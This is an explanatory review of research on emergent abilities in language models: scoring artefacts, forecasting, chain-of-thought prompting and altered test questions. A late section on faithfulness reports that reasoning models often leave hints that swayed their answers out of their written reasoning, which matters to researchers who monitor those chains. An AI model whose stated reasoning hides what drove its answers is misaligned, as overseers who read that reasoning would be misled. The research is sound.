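Since loss is a negative log probability, p = exp(−loss), and exact match on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L × loss). If each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, exact match on five-token answers rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%. The first tenfold increase removes more than one wrong token per answer on average but raises exact match by only about two percentage points.

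Small tests make gains look even more sudden. A model that gets 30% of tokens right will get about one in 400 five-token answers fully right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. Wide gaps in size between the largest models also make gains look more sudden.

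Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but they kept the independence assumption because the resulting curves resembled the published ones. This assumption can greatly affect the predicted score. If a model gets 90% of tokens right on five-token answers, its exact-match score could be as low as 50%, if no answer contains two errors, or as high as 90%, if every wrong answer has all its tokens wrong. The formula therefore shows only a possible effect of scoring, which has to be checked against data.

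Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, since the answer is usually a single letter. The usual rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and otherwise zero. On a question with two options, the model gains the full point when the probability of the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, and nothing more if it then rises to 99%. But the average score jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. If the questions varied widely in difficulty, they would switch at different sizes and the average would rise gradually.

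### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested GPT-3's arithmetic, using the four sizes then available through OpenAI's service, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as expected, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test problems, every model, even the smallest, scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

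These results show that the small models scored zero partly because the tests were small. They are weaker evidence about the jump itself, because scores on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion, and the service did not offer the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. As a rough check, the formula can be run backwards to estimate the accuracy per digit. If the answers are two digits long, this is the square root of the score, which is 30% at 2.7 billion parameters, 34% at 6.7 billion and 74% at 13 billion. Many of the answers have three digits, which calls for the cube root instead, but that also rises sharply at the last step, from 49% to 82%. Exact-match scoring therefore exaggerates the gain but does not fully explain it.

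For the second test, the researchers used published BIG-Bench results because they could not query most of the other models. They measured emergence by dividing the total improvement across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the result is 80/20, or 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, it is 80/1, or 80. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence by this measure. In Wei's hand-labelled list, only four rules did, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

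The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many tasks used those two rules. Several of the other 37 rules are specialised, such as five scores for gender bias. A more direct comparison used LaMDA, whose outputs on BIG-Bench are public. The researchers picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

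The third test deliberately created jumps in image models, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of sudden new abilities. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the curve resembled a published case of emergence. They got similar results with handwritten characters from many alphabets. Networks that reconstruct photographs also showed a jump when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off. The test shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

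"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that a few jumps might appear by chance because researchers had so many places to look. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give some 88,000 possible combinations. The paper's conclusions vary in strength. One passage calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while another says that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have such abilities, only that the earlier reports might well be mistaken.

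### Wei's replies

Wei and colleagues had already reported part of this in 2022. They measured cross-entropy loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was improving even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They considered the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there are no partly correct answers. The multiple-choice argument was a response to that point. Wei and colleagues also objected that strict marking of the final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly improve on problems with several steps.

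In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei then answered the new criticisms, partly by arguing that users need exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it does not rebut the criticism, which was about what a jump in exact match reveals about the model.

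A stronger reply was that some jumps remain when the measure changes. Cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend on a BIG-Bench task that involves converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. Wei also plotted several BIG-Bench scores that give partial credit and found sharp rises at the same threshold. These cases contradict the claim that continuous measures always give smooth curves, but they do not show how common such exceptions are.

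Some curves also fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Steady progress cannot produce this dip under the exact-match formula, because p⁵ rises whenever p does, so the models' answers must first have got worse in some way.

Wei's most important reply was that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. The smooth loss curves of 2022 had not let anyone predict where the jumps would come. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute, but Wei wrote that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it allowed such predictions.

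Some critics attributed the sudden jump to the graphs' logarithmic axis, so Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear one, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Others argued that with enough model sizes, any curve would be continuous. Wei accepted that a model with 1,000,001 parameters would hardly differ from one with 1,000,000, but argued that the curve would still be flat at first and rise later, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

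### Is the change abrupt?

The two sides were partly arguing about different questions: whether a change is abrupt, whether it is predictable, and whether it comes from a new mechanism inside the model. The answers can differ. For example, water freezes abruptly but at a predictable temperature.

Continuous measures can also mislead. Suppose a model learns to answer four-option questions with one of the letters A to D but knows nothing about the subject. The probability of the correct letter rises from almost zero to about 25%, and the loss falls a long way, although the model is still guessing. Earlier work had found smooth progress on BIG-Bench by tracking only the probability of correct options. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised this kind of objection to that work in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, since the probability of the wrong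 options can rise at the same time.

Du and his co-authors made a similar point about the Brier score, on which lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 doesn't show any ability to pick the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 does. Du and his co-authors applied this to the LaMDA graphs and concluded that only the largest model had done better than guessing on the four tasks shown, so the jump remained under the Brier score. They had to assume that the scores had been divided by the number of options.

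Their own experiment compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese), scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

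For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability that models gave the correct option and the Brier score. Neither improved on guessing until the loss reached the same threshold, and both then improved gradually. This supports a real point at which improvement begins more than it supports a sudden jump in ability.

Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition also yields a threshold in model size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when

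N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training a small model on more text lowers its loss, so models can reach the threshold at a smaller size. That would help explain how later models that were much smaller passed GPT-3's old thresholds. But the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. The researchers could not check the threshold on Pythia, a public family of models, because even the largest Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the work as shifting the debate from whether a measure is continuous to whether a model has crossed the baseline for the task.

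A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did on them. They scored each answer by the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. These movements roughly cancelled out at first, so the average hardly changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to rise for the second time.

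One hard question shows how a model can get worse by learning something. It asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. The smaller models gave this option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question said "does" instead of "doesn't". A model that knows some physics but misses the negation does worse on this question than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time.

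Wu and Lo found that average performance on MMLU and on BIG-Bench arithmetic still rose sharply after the threshold when measured with their continuous score. The jump disappeared only on the third task, a set of questions in Persian, where the new score gave a smooth curve. The U-shapes call for some caution, because the smaller models' results determined which questions counted as hard. Some questions would have been classed as hard because the smaller models did badly on them by chance, and larger models would then appear to recover on them.

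### Luck in training

Nearly all the graphs in this dispute show one model of each size. But training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order, so two runs of the same design can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 training runs at each size, varying only these random choices. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly could not, with few runs in between.

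As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers who can do only one run per size can therefore see a misleading pattern. If the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, one series of runs might fail twice and then succeed three times, which looks like a threshold at the third size. In another series, the threshold might appear at the fifth size, or the scores might go up and down.

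The two groups remained separate when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They concluded that each model had either learned the general method or had not, which goes against the view that better measures always make sudden gains look gradual. Their results also count against a fixed size threshold for success. No run succeeded below a certain size, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger one.

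Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored close to 0% and others scored 25% or more. Guessing earns 25%, so the runs near zero had failed to give valid answers. The split was mainly between runs that had learned the format of the test and runs that had not. Every run of a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above.

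Chance could also explain GPT-3's sudden gain in addition, since the 13-billion-parameter model may have come from a lucky training run or the 6.7-billion-parameter model from an unlucky one.

### Does a new mechanism appear?

A smooth overall loss is poor evidence that a model learns everything gradually, because it is an average over many kinds of text. If a model learns a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits up the loss and finds many abrupt changes that aren't visible in the total. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports an earlier example. In one altered version of BERT's training, the model's handling of phrases changed abruptly while its overall loss on new text appeared to change gradually.

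These studies follow a single model during training, whereas Wei's graphs compare finished models of different sizes. A skill could appear suddenly in training without appearing suddenly as models grow. Still, the studies show that abrupt learning is possible even when the loss curve is smooth, and some identify what changed inside the model.

The best-understood case is the induction head. An attention head is a component that uses earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds what followed A B the first time and predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these heads formed within a short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models first studied. In the same period, those models became much better at using earlier context, while the overall loss showed only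 a small bump. Researchers then found much better evidence than this shared timing that the heads caused the improvement. They changed the design so that one-layer models could form the mechanism. Those models gained an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports random variation, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained ten times at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the result may not apply to the models in Wei's graphs.

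An abrupt change in behaviour can also come from a mechanism that develops gradually. In experiments on grokking, a small network learns arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It soon memorises the training problems, but for a long time it does little better than chance on new ones, and then it quickly learns to solve them. Researchers who worked out the network's method found that the method had been forming gradually while scores on new problems were still flat. Barez and colleagues caution that these experiments differ from language-model training in many ways, including the amount of data and how often the network sees it.

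*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a hidden transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Statistics about the words the model produced changed abruptly early in training, though its loss did not. This result deserves little weight. It comes from a single tiny model, and the change in word counts could itself be a scoring effect, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

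Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them, and that nobody yet knows which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. Outsiders cannot find out for GPT-3 because they would need its unreleased parameters, and preferably copies of the model saved during training.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Even a smooth change can be hard to forecast. Suppose researchers expect a larger model to get between 80% and 90% of tokens right. On twenty-token answers, its exact-match score could then be anywhere from 1% to 12%, a roughly tenfold range. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) starts from a contrast that Wei also drew, that developers can predict training loss well but not particular abilities.

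Better measurement of small models solves part of the problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure very low success rates by sampling answers until one passes. A model with a 0.24% chance of success would need about 400 attempts on average, but this gives a usable number where an ordinary test would probably give zero. Researchers could then use small models to predict success rates on individual problems. This goes some way towards providing the evidence that Wei had found missing in 2023.

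Another method uses fine-tuning to predict whether an ability will emerge. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data lowers the threshold further. Barez and colleagues report that by measuring this shift, researchers could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is progress, but it would not have covered the 14-fold gap in compute between the full GPT-3 and the next-smaller version.

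Wu and Lo used their easy and hard questions to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to each group using only models below the threshold, extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this predicted the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the overall score. But they chose the shapes of the curves to suit patterns they had already seen, and they located the threshold by looking at the full graph, so a forecaster in 2020 would not have known that the next model was about to cross it.

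Some claims about prediction concern the easier problem of choosing between sets of training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites one such project, DataDecide, in which continuous measures made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. A developer can learn which of two datasets is better without learning when a score will rise sharply.

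Induction heads show that an abrupt change inside a model can be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates, U, before they appear:

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ

B is the batch size, the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the length of each sequence. The fitted values of β and γ are about −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the length cuts it by about a third. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in the fitted data. However, it predicts when a known mechanism will form, so researchers had to discover induction heads before they could fit it.

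Most proposed warning signs have the same limitation. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers nearly always study a finished model, identify the mechanism behind an ability and then look for early traces of it in copies saved during training. Few have published a forecast of a new ability before training the model that would test it.

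## Step-by-step prompting and the evidence for reasoning

The scores cited in the dispute over emergence depended on the prompt as well as the scoring rule, and many came from prompting models to answer immediately. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that a model could score far higher on maths problems, without further training, if the prompt led it to write out its working first.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates two kinds of prompt with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. To find out how many apples the cafeteria has now, a model must subtract and then add. Both prompts include a solved example about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.

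| | Solution in the example | Model's answer about the apples |
|---|---|---|
| Without steps | The answer is 11. | The answer is 27. |
| With steps | 2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes examples answered in written steps. Most of the maths experiments used eight such examples, which the researchers wrote by hand.

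### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

The idea had an earlier form in work on arithmetic and computer code. The models in this report are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to predict each token. A transformer that has to answer at once therefore can't spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) kept this architecture but had their models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, a model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 is 8, and finally 86. The model can read each result back when it predicts later tokens, so it doesn't have to hold the whole calculation internally.

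Most of these experiments involved fine-tuning. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits failed completely on longer ones without a scratchpad, but with one, their accuracy on longer sums rose with model size. In one test without fine-tuning, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, after a prompt with four examples. The scratchpad raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. But after fine-tuning on only 374 Python problems, a model correctly predicted the output of 5% of test programs with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

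Wei and colleagues wrote the steps as ordinary sentences in the prompt, so the models needed no fine-tuning. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps to solve. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The sizes of the OpenAI models are the researchers' assumptions.

| Model | Parameters | Examples without steps | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
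| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
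| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 57% was slightly above the previous best of 55%. The 55% came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of these problems and combined with a second model that checked its solutions.

The paper concluded that the method helped only at about 100 billion parameters, but in its results the method also tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, it raised that version's score from 7.3% to 73.7% and the 8-billion-parameter version's from 4.2% to 15.8%. The threshold therefore depends on the model family and the test. Below it, the method usually lowered scores, because small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of steps or never reached an answer.

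Part of the steep rise may be another effect of exact-match scoring. One wrong step in a chain can make the final answer wrong, just as one wrong token can, so steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden jump in the final score.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues prompted models without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed its text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight examples that lacked reasoning steps, it had reached only 15.6%. The largest PaLM rose from 12.5% to 43.0%, but the 62-billion-parameter version, which could use worked examples, rose only from 7.0% to 10.5%.

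The wording of the added phrase made a large difference. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with no added phrase, 57.5% with "Let's think" and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". Adding "Don't think. Just feel." or "Abrakadabra!" had little effect, with scores of 18.8% and 15.5%.

Some of the other reported gains came from the answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that many outputs were not valid answers. When the researchers ended the original prompt with a plain "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% without any steps. The GSM8K gain remained with the plain ending, as accuracy rose from 12.5% without steps to 40.5% with them.

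### Taking a vote among chains

Greedy decoding produces a single chain of reasoning, and an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4% and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%.

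Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose 40% of a model's reasoning chains end in the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, each reached by at most 10% of the chains. Of 40 chains, about 16 will give the right answer and about 4 the most common wrong one, so the vote will nearly always be right, even though a single chain is usually wrong. But if 45% of the chains reach the same wrong answer, the vote will usually pick that answer.

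The vote doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, unlike publishing the best of 40 attempts, but it takes about 40 times as much computation as a single attempt. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain did not help; PaLM scored 74.1% with weighted votes. The model gave its good and bad chains similar probabilities, so agreement among the chains was a better guide to the right answer than the probability of any one chain.

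### What a low score can show

The same 540-billion-parameter PaLM, with no change to its parameters, produced all the scores in this table.

| Procedure | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5 |
| Eight examples without steps | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with steps | 56.9 |
| Eight examples with steps, and a vote among 40 chains | 74.4 |

Before 2022, many researchers took low scores on such problems as a sign that making models larger would not be enough. Results from prompts without steps supported this view, since scores rose only from 4.9% to 17.9% as PaLM grew almost 70-fold. Wei and colleagues concluded instead that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because another procedure may elicit more.

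The original GPT-3 of 2020 shows the effect of step-by-step prompting particularly clearly because it had no instruction tuning. When Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, it scored 8.1% with ordinary examples and 44.3% with examples that included written steps, so the first figure badly understated its ability. With the same worked examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0%, so later training also mattered a great deal.

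A prompt may also fail because it was badly written, even if the model can do the task. Wei and colleagues tried to prompt a model to reverse a list of five items by writing out steps. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but with a third colleague's prompt the model solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the paper might have listed reversal as something the model couldn't do.

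This weakens the evidence from many of the failures that Marcus and Davis collected, since most of their prompts asked for an immediate continuation. But text-davinci-002 still failed Davis's four eclipse questions when he asked it to reason step by step.

The lower-bound argument can also overstate what a model could already do, because a prompt can supply the ability it seems to reveal. In one chain-of-thought test, a model had to join the last letters of two words, turning "Amy Brown" into "yn". The examples in the prompt spelled out the entire method, and the researchers acknowledged that the model only had to repeat it with new letters. "Let's think step by step" is better evidence of an existing ability because it doesn't explain how to solve the problem.

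### Do the examples teach the model anything?

Wei and colleagues left open whether a network that writes such steps is "actually" reasoning, but they tested some simpler explanations. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with written steps. It scored 6.1% when the steps came after the answer, so the gain did not come merely from having the explanations in the prompt. It scored 6.4% when its examples replaced the steps with a row of dots, which gave it extra tokens without content. This is weaker evidence that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use the dots for computation.

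The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that led to correct answers. Nearly all were sound, and one or two reached the answer by luck (the paper gives both figures). Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. These results show that LaMDA's correct answers usually came with sound steps, but they don't show how the model learned to produce those steps.

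In February 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, a study of simpler tasks by Min, Lyu and colleagues, had raised doubts about whether models learn from the examples in a prompt at all. The researchers gave models 16 labelled examples but chose the labels at random, so a glowing review might be marked "negative". They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored each model both by the probability of the label given the text and by the probability of the text given the label, and counted each pairing of model and scoring method as a separate model, for a total of 12.

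Across 26 datasets, all of them classification or multiple-choice tasks, random labels generally cost the models no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes often did more harm:

- When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, several models lost 3 to 16 points.
- When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points.
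- When they removed the pairing of texts with labels, the examples helped little or not at all.

There were some exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no examples. Min and colleagues noted that later work by others found substantial losses from reversed labels. The labels therefore had some influence, but much less than in ordinary training, where a model has no other way to learn what they mean. The researchers tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

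A maths problem is a harder test, because a model cannot solve it by choosing from a short list of labels. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (December 2022), Wang, Min and colleagues rewrote the steps in every example so that they no longer led logically to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, with no explanation for the 6.

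Researchers gave these prompts to text-davinci-002 with 800 GSM8K questions. Other versions kept the logic but put the steps in the wrong order, or used numbers and wording unrelated to the example question.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 |
| Numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

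When the examples contained invalid steps, the model kept 81% of its score and 73% of the improvement over prompts without steps. When its answers were right, its steps were almost always valid, and overall its chains looked just like those it wrote after valid examples. Unrelated steps hurt performance much more. In 15 of 20 chains the researchers checked, the model also went off topic, often to stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

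The paper plays down the accuracy lost to invalid reasoning steps more than its data justify. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. It was the prompt with valid examples on 134 of them and the prompt with invalid examples on 62. This split is very unlikely to be due to chance, so valid logic in the examples helped, though less than one might expect.

One interpretation is that the examples in a chain-of-thought prompt only demonstrate a format, in which the model writes several connected sentences about the numbers in the question and ends with an answer. The model could follow this format without learning anything about arithmetic from the examples. This interpretation is consistent with the finding that unrelated steps in the examples hurt performance. If it is right, success with a chain-of-thought prompt does not show that a model can learn to reason from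 eight examples.

The more generous reading is that the prompt calls up an ability the model had already learned. The model read invalid steps and wrote valid ones, so it must have learned to do so in training. Wang and colleagues accepted both points and concluded that the examples mainly elicit skills that models already have. They also noted that if the task was to imitate the examples, the model failed it, because it followed its training instead of the prompt.

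The two readings are compatible, since a format can elicit the ability. Together they partly answer the question Brown and colleagues left open in 2020. On these tasks, the model seems mostly to recognise a kind of problem it learned in training. The experiments don't settle whether it applies a general method or matches many familiar patterns. Researchers have tried to find out by altering the questions and searching the training data.

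### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought without a special prompt. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of output more likely. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company. For problems with checkable answers, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so it encourages text that helps the model answer correctly, whether or not that text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. That accuracy matters more now than in 2022 because some researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading the chains.

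One common test uses a hint. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with an opening line in which a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite 2025 work in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable comparison, in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more likely to acknowledge hints than ordinary models, though it covered only one type of hint.

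A chain that leaves out the hint is an incomplete explanation, but its steps may still have produced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. The hint would then change the steps somewhat, and those steps would lead the model to a different answer.

Changing a step is a more direct test. Jia and Mu took chains that had led Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to the right answer. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The two tests used different types of error, so the researchers also tried matching ones. When they changed numbers in the reasoning steps for hard BIG-Bench arithmetic, the final answer became wrong in 64.5%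 of cases, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than the kind of error. Errors spread less often in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

The GSM8K result shows that a single written step often had little effect on the answer when the problem was easy for the model. It does not prove that the steps were useless, because the model could still read the question and ignore a wrong number in the steps, as a person who noticed the mistake would.

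In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity while it was still writing. On easy factual questions from MMLU, the classifiers could often identify the answer long before it was apparent from the text. Stopping the models early on these questions removed up to 80% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. On difficult science questions it removed only up to 30%, and more of the reasoning seemed to happen during the writing. When a model changed course in its text, the predicted answer nearly always shifted sharply somewhere in the same response, so these changes were not only in the text.

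The text a model writes while working through a problem can contribute to its computation without explaining that computation well. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should treat the tokens as stored intermediate results that the model uses in its next round of computation, and should not assume that their English meaning describes the process. For example, the carried 1 in a scratchpad is useful to the model whether or not it explains anything to a reader. *Position* (2025) objects to calling such tokens "thinking" and also criticises using a chain's length to measure effort.

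These studies tested newer models, and their results on easy problems do not apply directly to PaLM. Gemma-2-9B solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems in Jia and Mu's test, while the largest PaLM solved 17.9% without written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well, and PaLM needed them on GSM8K. LaMDA's results also suggest that the model used its written steps, since they helped only when they came before the answer.

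## Altered test questions: analogy, false belief and planning

The prompting experiments had not settled whether models like GPT-3 had learned general methods for solving problems or depended on having read very similar text. Researchers therefore altered the tests, keeping the logic of each problem but changing its symbols, wording or rules. They then checked whether the models did worse, since a model that had learned a general method should still solve the altered problems.

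A model that gets 90% on ordinary addition may know how to add, or it may have absorbed many sums from the web, and the score alone doesn't show which. Addition in base 9 is a better test of the method. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 makes 100. A model that knows how to carry only has to do it at a different point, while one that recalls ordinary sums will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

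*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes this experiment and others like it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over. But the researchers concluded that the models also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

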